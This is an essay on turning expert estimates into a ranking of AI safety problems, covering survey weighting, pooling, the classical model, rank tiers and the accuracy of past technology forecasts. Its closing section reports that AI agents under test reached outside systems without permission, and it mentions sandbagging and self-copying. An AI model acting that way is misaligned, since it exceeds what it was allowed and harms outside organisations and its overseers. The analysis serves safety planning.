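Each expert could rate their own field and two others that the organisers choose at random. The organisers can then publish the specialists' average beside the outsiders' average so planners can see the gap. Part of the gap reflects specialists' greater knowledge rather than bias. To separate the two, the organisers could give half the outsiders a short briefing on the field. If their answers move towards the specialists', lack of information explained at least part of the gap. Cross-field rating makes the questionnaire longer, so fewer people will probably complete it.

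People from neighbouring fields, engineers who install security systems, and generalist forecasters have less to gain from a high ranking. They also know less, and Li's estimate suggests that replacing specialists altogether would do more harm than good. It makes more sense for specialists to list the steps, obstacles and past examples, and for outsiders to use that list to make their own estimates of how long the job will take. Specialists would still decide what goes on the list, so at least one outsider should look for missing steps.

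O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own research, because the survey was anonymous. Saeri and colleagues note that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, but they published answers only in aggregate and without names. Organisers can ask for a respondent's field, type of employer and main source of funding without asking for a name. In a small community, even these details may identify someone, such as the only government interpretability researcher who took part. Broad categories reduce this risk but make the analysis less precise.

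Saeri and colleagues suggest weighting future samples to represent different groups better. Suppose 40 university researchers estimate a preparation time of eight years on average, and ten company researchers estimate four. The unweighted average is 7.2 years. If half the field works at universities and half at companies, the weighted average is six years.

This gives each company researcher four times the weight of a university researcher, so the result depends heavily on ten people. The 50 answers now provide about as much precision as 32 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*², where *w* is each person's weight. The organisers also have to know the true make-up of the field, which nobody has counted for AI safety. Weights also can't replace people who are missing entirely. If nobody who manufactures secure hardware joined the panel,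 the organisers have no such person's answer to weight and will have to ask someone who does that work.

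## Turning the answers into a ranking

The organisers have to choose how to combine the experts' estimates for each problem and which quantity to sort the problems by. Either choice can change which problem comes first.

### Averaging dates and averaging distributions

If each expert gives a single number, the organisers can take the mean or the median. If five experts answer 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5 years, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last expert answers 50 instead of 5, the mean rises to 12 and the median stays at 3. The median also works when one expert answers "never", which makes a mean impossible to calculate.

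Dropping answers such as "not within 20 years" makes the estimated lead time too short. If seven experts answer 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and three answer "later than 20", the median is nine years. Without those three, it falls to six. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) keeps such cases when forecasting the first hard freeze of autumn. A weather simulation that ends before any hard freeze still counts as evidence that the freeze will come late.

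If experts give whole distributions instead of single numbers, the organisers can average them in two ways. Averaging probabilities, also called linear pooling, means averaging, for each year, the experts' probabilities that the event will happen by then. Averaging quantiles means separately averaging the experts' 10% dates, their 50% dates and their 90% dates.

The results can be very different. In this invented example, one expert gives 1, 2 and 4 years as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for a need date, and another gives 10, 20 and 40 years. Both distributions are lognormal.

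| | Median | Chance that the need date comes within three years |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2 years | 77% |
| Second expert | 20 years | Under 0.1% |
| Average of probabilities | 6.3 years | 39% |
| Average of quantiles | 11 years | Under 1% |

A planner whose work takes three years would start at once if the estimate were 39% but might well wait if it were 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with one hump near two years and another near 20, so the experts' disagreement is visible, whereas averaging the quantiles gives a single hump around 11 years. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes the same contrast for normal distributions.

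Statisticians disagree about whether to average experts' probabilities or their quantiles. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that the two averages have the same mean but that the average of quantiles always has a smaller variance. Averaging quantiles also did better on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. One theoretical reason to favour it is that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated experts produces a distribution that is too wide.

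Few experts are that well calibrated, though. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 530 experts in science, engineering and public health, and about three-quarters failed a statistical test of calibration. The paper calls averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake" because it produces highly overconfident results. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), averaged quantiles failed the test in 18 of 33 studies, while averaged probabilities failed it in only one, according to the results table.

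AI safety experts are probably more like these panels than like economists, who can check their forecasts against results every quarter. Averaging probabilities is therefore the better default for ranking safety problems. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two averages, which could serve as a check.

Organisers can also combine the probabilities for a given year using the median or the geometric mean of the odds instead of the mean. If five experts put the chance of a need date within two years at 2%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 60%, the mean is 22%, the median is 5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 10%. The geometric mean of the odds responds more strongly than the mean to answers near 0% or 100%. In an example from Adamczewski, one forecast stays at 10% while the other changes from 1% to 0.1%. The mean falls only from 5.5%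 to about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But the geometric mean of the odds is undefined when some people answer 0% and others 100%, as happens in surveys of AI researchers.

Adamczewski chose the median for his own analysis, with "very low" confidence that it improved on the mean. For safety problems the mean seems preferable, because two worried experts out of five may know something the others don't. The median in the example above would be the same if those two had answered 6%.

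Even a planner who wants a single date should combine the experts' distributions before finding the median. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, whereas the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 49 studies, the average of medians typically missed the truth by about one and a half times as much as the median of the averaged distributions.

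### Giving more weight to experts who do well on tests

So far every expert's answers have had equal weight. Some organisers give more weight to people who rate their own expertise highly, as *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) does for estimates of how well security controls work. Self-ratings are a weak basis for weights, because the Austrian technology study found that people who rated themselves highest were also the most optimistic.

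The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which tests the experts instead. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers about ten questions from the field whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out. For each question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between her 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between her 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above her 95% quantile.

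The calibration score measures how far her results depart from this pattern. With *N* questions, *s* for the share of true answers that fell in each of the four bins and *p* for the share expected there, the organisers calculate

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, which the organisers read from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It falls steeply as true answers land outside the range. These are the scores for ten questions when the results are symmetrical:

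| True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

A second score, for informativeness, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow, so experts can't do well just by giving enormous ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions.

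Calibration affects the product much more than informativeness does. The expert with six misses gets only about 1/150 of the weight, even if she is three times as informative as the expert with two.

### How well the classical model works

Researchers usually can't check the real forecasts, so they test the weights on test questions they have held back. Colson and Cooke took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, set the weights using 80% of the questions in each, and scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

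These wins are on a score that multiplies calibration by informativeness. The weighted forecasts were somewhat worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but won overall because they were about twice as informative. A planner who mainly worries that a need date will come earlier than forecast may prefer equal weighting.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons judged the model by its own formula and on the same questions that had set the weights. Setting the weights on some questions and testing on the others solves the second problem but not the first. Colson and Cooke also cite a test that used a different measure, in which the median of the weighted forecast was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions come from splitting the same 62 studies in every possible way, so they are much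 weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Other researchers got less favourable results by leaving out one question at a time. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance, because the test removed that tail from the evidence used to set the weights.

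The weights can also depend heavily on which questions are used to set them. Cooke and colleagues describe a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions. Across the 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 questions to set the weights, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

Still, the differences between experts are probably not just luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see how much calibration would vary by chance. If only chance were involved, two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, but 20 did. Much of the evidence for the model comes from Cooke and his collaborators, but they have published their data for others to check.

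### Why safety problems lack good test questions

The method requires test questions that resemble the real ones, but there are hardly any for need dates because the catastrophes that matter most haven't happened.

Preparation time is easier to test. Organisers could ask experts how many months a developer took to introduce a security control, or how long a government took to set up a testing institute. Unpublished projects would be the best source of questions, because experts can't remember or look up the answers. In a small field, though, some of the panel may have worked on those projects.

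*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions about the future over questions about the past. For example, a panel could predict what the best model will score on a hacking test in six months. People who follow AI benchmarks closely would have an advantage on this question, but they may have no special insight into how long it takes to persuade five companies to adopt a safeguard.

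Records of past harm are unreliable for checking experts' answers. Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Databases of software vulnerabilities also typically don't record whether AI played a part.

The answers to different questions about AI tend to share a cause. If progress is unexpectedly fast in one year, experts will probably be wrong in the same direction about coding, mathematics and hacking, and the classical model would count this as many separate errors. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that in three studies of politics and economics, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In the paper's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test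 that only 5% should have failed.

More questions don't necessarily solve this. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

For now, equal weights are the sensible default for safety problems. Organisers who find ten or more reasonable test questions can calculate the ranking twice, once with equal weights and once with weights based on how well each expert answered those questions. If a problem's position differs greatly between the two rankings, they should look at which experts caused the difference and what reasons they gave.

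### Three problems, five experts

The next decision is what to sort by. In this invented example, five experts have estimated the lead time (*L*) and preparation time (*P*) of three problems, in years:

| Expert | A: *L* | A: *P* | B: *L* | B: *P* | C: *L* | C: *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
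| 5 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

As before, the solution is late if *P* is greater than *L*, or if *P* + 1 is greater than *L* when work starts a year from now. The same answers can put any of the three problems first:

| Measure | A | B | C | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median lead time, shortest first | 3 years | 10 years | 2 years | C |
| Median preparation time, longest first | 2 years | 8 years | 6 years | B |
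| Experts whose answers imply lateness if work starts now | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | C |
| Extra experts if work starts a year later | 3 | 0 | 0 | A |

The last row shows what a planner would lose by waiting, which can't be seen by sorting the problems by how close the danger is (lead time) or how long the work takes (preparation time). Experts 1, 2 and 4 think a team starting on problem A today would finish just in time, so a year's delay would make it late. None of the experts thinks a year's delay matters for B, which has at least two years to spare, or decides the outcome for C, which will be late either way.

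The calculation has to find each expert's slack, which is their lead time minus their own preparation time, before taking the median. For A, the median lead time minus the median preparation time is one year, which suggests that the team could wait a year, but the median of the experts' individual slacks is zero. Mixing different people's answers can also produce a delay that none of them predicted. Expert 1's lead time for B is eight years and expert 4's preparation time is ten, which together would make B two years late, although both experts think there is time.

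Counting experts treats each estimate as exact. If each number is instead the median of a lognormal distribution, with the spreads from the earlier worked example and no correlation, the organisers can calculate each expert's chance of lateness and average the five:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of lateness if work starts now | 38% | 32% | 86% |
| If work starts a year later | 58% | 38% | 91% |
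| Increase | 19 points | 6 points | 5 points |

A still loses most from a delay. But the count of "0 of 5" made A look safe, even though three of the experts had given equal times for the danger and the work, which means an even chance of being late. The averages also show that B would lose something by waiting. Organisers should use the chances if they have them, and keep the count of experts as a simpler way to explain the result.

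### What to do when starting now isn't enough

B and C both score zero on the count of extra late answers, but for opposite reasons. A planner who read only that row might postpone both, which would probably be a mistake for C.

On the experts' estimates, the world would spend 4, 4, 2, 5 and 2 years exposed to C before a solution was in use, an average of 3.4 years. Waiting a year raises that average to 4.4 years. For A, the same wait raises it from zero to 0.6 years. Delay therefore adds more exposure for C than for A, which matters if harm builds up with every unprotected year, as it might with AI-assisted fraud. If the harm happens once and can't be undone, as with stolen model weights, having a solution after four years instead of five may achieve little, because the theft has probably already happened.

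For C, measures that postpone the need date matter more than an early start. The table shows what they could do if work also starts today:

| Need date postponed by | Experts who expect the solution on time | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 of 5 | 3.4 years |
| 2 years | 2 of 5 | 1.4 years |
| 4 years | 4 of 5 | 0.2 years |

Some AI companies have said they will pause deployment or tighten security when a model crosses a capability threshold. If C is the misuse of one such capability, holding back the models that have it could postpone the need date. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that most of these thresholds are qualitative, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift", so it may not be clear when a model has crossed one. A competitor that keeps releasing models could also undo the delay.

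Postponing the need date helps only if people use the extra time. If the need date and the start of research both move four years later, the average exposure is 3.4 years again. Partial safeguards that are ready sooner could reduce the harm in the meantime.

### Adding stakes, cost and dependence

Being late on one problem may do far more harm than being late on another, so organisers can multiply the increase in the chance of lateness by the harm that lateness would cause. In the example, a year's delay raises that chance by 19 percentage points for A and 6 for B, so B ranks above A if being late on B would be more than about 3.3 times as harmful. This weighting doesn't work with the count of experts, because the delay added no late answers for B, and its result would be zero however harmful lateness would be.

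The harm estimates have to be ratios. A rating of 4 on a five-point scale doesn't mean twice the harm of a 2, so experts should say how many times worse one failure would be than another. If harm builds up over time, the organisers can estimate C by multiplying the extra years of exposure by the harm per year.

Staffing can reverse the order again. If being late on B is four times as harmful as being late on A, B leads by 23 to 19. But if starting B this year takes 20 researchers and starting A takes five, A prevents more than three times as much expected harm per researcher. The relevant figure is the extra staff needed to start now instead of next year, which may be small for a long project that begins with two people writing a specification.

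Problems can also depend on each other. If work on B can't begin until A is solved, perhaps because B needs a test that A will produce, each expert's finishing date for B is the sum of the two preparation times: 8, 10, 7, 13 and 11 years. If A starts now, only expert 4's answers make B late. If A starts a year later, B is late for experts 1, 2 and 4. Delaying A therefore threatens both problems, although B on its own could have waited two years. Organisers should ask which solutions each problem needs and give every early step the deadline of the work that relies on it.

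Dates can be correlated even when the work doesn't overlap, because faster AI progress would bring many need dates forward at once. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the number of correlations grows much faster than the number of quantities, from ten pairs for five quantities to 45 for ten. Most AI risk models assume no correlations, which is rarely justified. Twelve safety problems with two dates each would have 276 pairs of dates, far too many to ask experts about.

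A more practical approach is to have the experts answer once for fast AI progress and once for slow, then rank the problems in each case. If several problems have early need dates in the fast case, the same few specialists may have to work on all of them at once, and a plan that staffs the problems one after another would then fail.

### Rank ranges and tiers

A published ranking looks equally firm whether five people or 500 produced it. Organisers can show how firm it is by resampling the experts, as in the newborn-health study. They draw 1,000 random panels of the original size, allowing an expert to appear more than once in a panel. They then rank the problems again for each panel and report the range that covers the middle 90% of each problem's ranks.

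If we add a fourth problem, D, for which experts 3 and 5 think a year's delay would make the work late, A beats D by three experts to two on the real panel. In a resampled panel, A wins whenever at least three of the five draws are expert 1, 2 or 4, which happens 68% of the time. D wins in the other 32%, so the panel gives only weak grounds for putting A first.

If the two experts who worry about delaying D were instead experts 1 and 2, who also worry about A, the count would still be three to two. But D could never beat A, because every draw that counts for D would also count for A. The two would tie in about a third of the panels, and A would win in the rest. The organisers must therefore draw whole experts, with all their answers, rather than resample each problem separately.

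When a panel is small, resampling can make the ranking look more certain than it is. A ranks above both B and C in 99% of the resampled panels, but only five people answered, and a sixth might have thought that B was about to become urgent.

If the ranges overlap heavily, the organisers should publish tiers. One workable rule is to separate two problems only if one beats the other in at least 90% of the resampled panels. This rule puts A and D in the same tier under the first version of D. Sometimes a problem can't be separated from either of its neighbours, although the neighbours clearly differ from each other. No tier boundary then fits the results well, and a chart of the ranges will show them more accurately.

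Tiers are most useful when their names describe what to do. In the example, A and D belong under "start this year". B belongs under "start within two years", because three experts think a later start would miss the need date. C needs its own label, such as "postpone the danger and start now". The experts didn't settle whether A or D should come first, so a funder who can afford only one can choose between them by cost or staff availability.

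A rank range shows how much the result depends on who happened to be on the panel, not how much the experts disagree. With thousands of respondents, resampling gives a very narrow range around the average even if their opinions differ widely. Adamczewski therefore recommends showing the middle half of individual forecasts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that machines could do all human work by 2048, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

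A wide spread in the experts' answers can change the plan for a safety problem. If half the panel puts the need date two years away and half puts it 20 years away, it makes sense to build a basic safeguard within two years, start the slower research alongside it, and find out why the experts disagree. They might disagree about a fact that somebody can check, such as whether a factory can make a security chip by next year. Publishing each expert's paired answers anonymously would also let a funder with different views about harm or cost re-rank the problems.

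## How accurate expert lead-time estimates have been

Resampling shows how much a ranking depends on who answered, but checking whether the experts' dates were right requires comparing them with later events. Hardly any forecasts about safety problems can be checked this way yet, so the best place to start is with older forecasts about technology in general.

### Japan's record since 1971

Japan has run a national Delphi survey of technology about every five years since 1971. Experts estimate when each of several hundred developments will happen, looking about 30 years ahead, and the median estimate becomes the forecast. The developments range from discoveries and prototypes to technologies in widespread use.

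For NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy asked specialist subcommittees which topics from the first two surveys, of 1971 and 1977, had come true by 1996. The table groups the topics by the date that experts had originally forecast:

| Forecast date | 1971 survey: fully realised | 1971 survey: at least partly | 1977 survey: fully realised | 1977 survey: at least partly |
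|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 45% | 86% | – | – |
| 1981–1985 | 37% | 76% | 40% (all dates up to 1985) | 87% |
| 1986–1990 | 20% | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–1995 | 9% | 35% | 16% | 54% |
| 1996–2000 | 9% | 26% | 7% | 30% |
| After 2000 | 3% | 22% | 2% | 18% |

If developments had about an even chance of arriving before their forecast dates, roughly half the topics due in 1991–1995, or slightly more, should have been realised by 1996. Only 9% of those from the first survey and 16% of those from the second had been fully realised. If partly realised topics count, the shares rise to 35% and 54%, which means the first panel's dates were too early and the second's were about right.

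The experts were much better at putting topics in order. Within 25 years of the first survey, 86% of the topics they expected soonest had been at least partly realised, and this share fell steadily to 22% for the topics they expected last. They could also identify some topics that would not be fully realised. In the second survey, at least 30% of respondents said "never" for each of 20 topics, and the subcommittees found that none of these had been fully realised. These results are encouraging for a planner who needs to decide the order of work, but less so for one who needs to know whether a three-year job will fit before a deadline.

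Some developments arrived earlier than experts predicted. The 1977 panel expected data from unmanned probes to the outermost planets and beyond by 1999, but Voyager 2 passed Uranus in 1986 and Neptune in 1989. Yokoo (2011) recounts in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that experts in the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming.

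### What counts as realised

The subcommittees called a topic partly realised if one of its parts had happened, if some of its requirements had been met, or if its wording was too vague to settle the matter. The strict count, which excludes these topics, is the better guide to preparation time because a partly built safeguard may not stop a theft. A dangerous ability may do harm even when only partly developed, so the lenient count, which includes them, is more relevant to need dates. Read this way, the Japanese record is mainly a warning against short estimates of preparation time.

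One topic in the fifth survey, published in 1992, closely resembles a safety problem. The experts expected that by 2009 better verification would let engineers write large programs quickly and without errors. Yokoo lists this advance as unrealised and gives technical difficulty as the reason.

Later reviews of the Japanese surveys report a higher success rate. Yokoo found that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly, and that the remaining 30% did not shrink over time. The Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) assessed 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and also found a rate of about 70%. Its researchers first looked for press releases and news reports, then questioned experts about the topics this evidence couldn't settle, and finally took the results to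 specialist meetings.

Both 70% figures measure whether the developments happened, not whether they happened on time. Yokoo explains that the review panels didn't compare expected years with actual ones because it is often hard to say exactly when a development happened. A technology that experts expected in 1985 and that arrived in 2005 would count as a success, even though a 20-year error would be a failure for a planner with a deadline.

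The strict success rate also fell from survey to survey. According to the institute's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), 28% of the topics in the first survey had fully come true about 20 years later, compared with 10% in the fifth. This doesn't prove that experts got worse, because the mix of topics also changed. About 24% of the first survey's topics had near-term forecasts, compared with under 2% of the fifth's. The share of topics that required widespread use rose from 19% to 27%, and the institute notes that these depend on social conditions and often end up in the "partly" category. Comparing success rates between panels therefore requires checking whether the questions were equally hard.

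### When the date keeps moving away

Repeated surveys provide a second kind of evidence. The sixth survey included 382 topics from the fifth. The average forecast date for these topics moved 6.3 years later, from late 2006 to early 2013. The date became at least three years later for 342 topics and at least three years earlier for only two. Since the surveys were about five years apart, the experts on average thought these developments were slightly further away than before.

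The choice of topics explains only part of this delay. Organisers have no reason to repeat a question about something that has already happened, so the repeated list contains more slow topics. But if a development has a median wait of 15 years and a log standard deviation of 0.6, learning that it hasn't happened after five years moves the median date by less than half a year. Even with a much wider log standard deviation of 1, the date moves by just under three years, less than half of the 6.3-year shift.

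Experts have repeatedly pushed back their estimates for treatments to stop cancer from spreading. In the 1992 survey, they expected practical use in 2007, and in 1997 they expected it in 2013. By the ninth survey, which the institute carried out in 2009 and 2010, they expected general clinical use in 2032, so the expected wait had grown from 15 years to more than 20.

However, NISTEP reported alongside the ninth survey that life science and medical topics had tended to arrive earlier than experts forecast, and it considers the Delphi method weak at predicting breakthroughs. Fields that need large infrastructure did worst. Of the first-survey topics that the subcommittees assessed, only 25% in energy had come at least partly true, compared with 65% in the information division.

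A second Delphi round may correct a little of the bias towards early dates. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the question in Japan's tenth survey moved the forecast date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics, which is a small shift compared with the delays above.

### Records from other countries and fields

Britain ran a national Delphi survey in the 1990s. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, compared some of its estimates with what had happened and found that these experts were also too optimistic. This result and the Austrian finding that self-rated experts were the most hopeful about their own technologies make it unlikely that only Japanese surveys produce dates that are too early.

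A conservation exercise shows that experts can identify issues that will become important without predicting when. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 little-known issues that a panel had picked in 2009 because they might matter for wildlife. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had since had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

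Eleven of the 15 issues mattered at least moderately within a decade, which is a good result for a list of obscure subjects. But some of the people who judged the outcome had also run the original scan, and nobody had kept a list of rejected issues for comparison. If half of the rejected issues had also become important, 11 out of 15 would be much less impressive. A safety panel could easily allow for this comparison by saving the items that just missed its ranking.

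*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and so were those that used quantitative methods. Expert estimates of a distant need date have neither advantage.

Experts have generally expected ordinary technologies to arrive earlier than they did, especially when "arrival" means widespread use. The recent record in AI looks different.

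### What happened to forecasts about AI

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI and others in subjects such as nuclear weapons and biology. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, and later exchanged arguments with members of the other group. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

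AI experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about the risk from AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the tournament also included questions with near dates. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared these with events. The table shows the chances that each group had given to four AI results that came about:

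| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The superforecasters' median date for the olympiad result was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, about three years after the forecasts.

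Four surprises in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because they share one cause, the rapid improvement of large language models. The check also doesn't settle the argument about catastrophe, since someone who underestimated an AI's mathematics score could still be right that AI is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the near-term questions, and the people who did well on them did not share a distinctive view of long-term risk.

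More recent forecasters may be making the same mistake. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, which drew on its expert panel LEAP, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In 2022, superforecasters had given later dates than experts for the olympiad. In the panel's April 2026 questions, they gave earlier dates than experts for AI completing eight-hour software tasks, so a planner can't assume that either group will always give the later dates.

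In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers have moved their estimates earlier. In the 2022 survey they expected machines to be doing every task in 38 years, and in December 2024 they expected it in only 18. The time that passed between the two accounts for only about two years of that 20-year drop.

These revisions show how quickly a ranking based on such dates can become outdated, but not whether the dates are accurate, since the event hasn't happened and the latest date could also be wrong. The forecast moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone. The date for automating every occupation has been less steady. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then started moving closer.

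Researchers' forecasts for individual tasks can be checked more directly. In the 2016 survey, they expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but language models could do this passably by early 2023. They expected AI to translate languages by 2024, which was about right for many common languages.

### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Two forecasts from the sixth Japanese survey suggest an explanation. Experts in three fields expected various kinds of electric car to come into practical or widespread use between 2011 and 2014. One of these topics, which defined widespread use as more than 10% of the world's cars, was forecast for 2013, when electric cars still made up well under 1% of new sales. Experts in four fields expected portable voice translators between 2010 and 2013. By 2011 a free phone app could translate simple spoken phrases between some languages.

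Both forecasts were made about 15 years ahead, and the experts agreed closely on each. The car depended on cheaper batteries, factories, charging points and millions of buyers, while translation could spread as software on phones that people already owned. The near-term tournament results fit this pattern, since participants who underestimated AI progress had overestimated progress in climate technologies, which also need factories and equipment.

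Simple arithmetic can produce both errors, even if an expert judges every part correctly. Suppose a technology has to pass through four stages in turn: research, engineering, manufacture and adoption. An expert correctly estimates a median of two years for each stage and adds them up to get eight years. If the stages are independent and lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 0.8, the median total is about ten years, because a bad overrun adds more time than a quick stage can save.

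Suppose five laboratories are trying to pass the same benchmark, and each one's time to success has a median of eight years and a log standard deviation of 0.6. If their efforts are independent, the median wait for the first success is only about four years. An expert who thinks about one typical laboratory will answer eight years, which is about twice as long. The gap is smaller in practice because real laboratories copy each other and rely on the same methods, but it doesn't disappear.

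Benchmarks are also solved quickly for other reasons. Their designers usually choose tasks just beyond the best current models, since researchers learn little from a test that every model fails completely. Developers can then make thousands of attempts, see the score each time, and have a result count without anyone needing to buy it or change a law.

The combination is bad for safety planning. A need date is more like the race, because the danger may begin when the first of many developers builds a capable system or the first attacker learns to use it. Preparation is more like the chain, as with the sandbagging test in the earlier questionnaire. Researchers would have to invent a method and all five of the largest developers would have to adopt it, so the finishing date would depend on the slowest developer.

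Experts may therefore overestimate lead time and underestimate preparation time for the same problem. In the earlier worked example, the medians were four years of lead time and three of preparation, which gave a 36% chance of being late. If each median is off by one year, so that the true values are three years of lead time and four of preparation, the chance is 64%.

The tournament's experts underestimated the speed of AI progress on all four measures. Self-selection may instead make a safety panel's lead times too short, but a planner still shouldn't assume that specialists' dates already allow for unexpectedly fast progress.

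### How far benchmark dates inform need dates

Passing a benchmark doesn't in itself cause harm, and the 2025 olympiad result didn't create a need date for anything. A model that passes a hacking test is dangerous only if its targets are poorly defended and either somebody can misuse it or it acts on its own. The time before a need date therefore depends partly on conditions outside the laboratory.

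Lead time has two parts, the wait for a capability and the gap between that capability and serious harm. Suppose experts expect a capability in four years and serious harm two years later, for a total lead time of six years. If capabilities arrive in half the expected time, the first part shrinks to two years and the lead time to four. Halving the whole six years would give three, but that would also shorten the gap between capability and harm, where nobody has observed the same error.

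The second part is uncertain for other reasons. A company may withhold a capable model, or release it with safeguards that last only a month. Criminals may take years to adopt new technology, as ordinary businesses do. But the gap can also be zero. If an AI agent misuses an ability during a test, harm may begin before any public benchmark records it.

For these reasons, the benchmark record is good evidence against comfortable lead times that depend on AI staying weak, but poor evidence for a particular need date. Organisers can use it by asking experts to estimate the two parts separately, then checking whether the ranking changes when they halve the first. Problems that change tier deserve a closer look because their ranking depends more on the benchmark forecast.

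### One ranking compared with events

By October 2026, events relevant to one published safety ranking had occurred. O'Brien and colleagues ran a one-round survey in early 2025, in which experts considered it important to prevent models from copying themselves to outside machines and to harden the interfaces that control access to models. The experts doubted that $10 million would bring much progress on either within two years. The two areas ranked 58th and 44th out of 76, respectively.

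In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents under test had reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). According to a July Anadolu Agency report, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly.

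The two disclosures are not enough to conclude that the experts were right about importance, or that the ranking was wrong to put these areas so low. The agents reached outside systems, but neither disclosure described a model copying itself to another machine, which the lower-ranked area covers. The area on access control deals largely with who can use a model and through which interfaces. Containing an agent during a test overlaps with both areas but is not the same as either.

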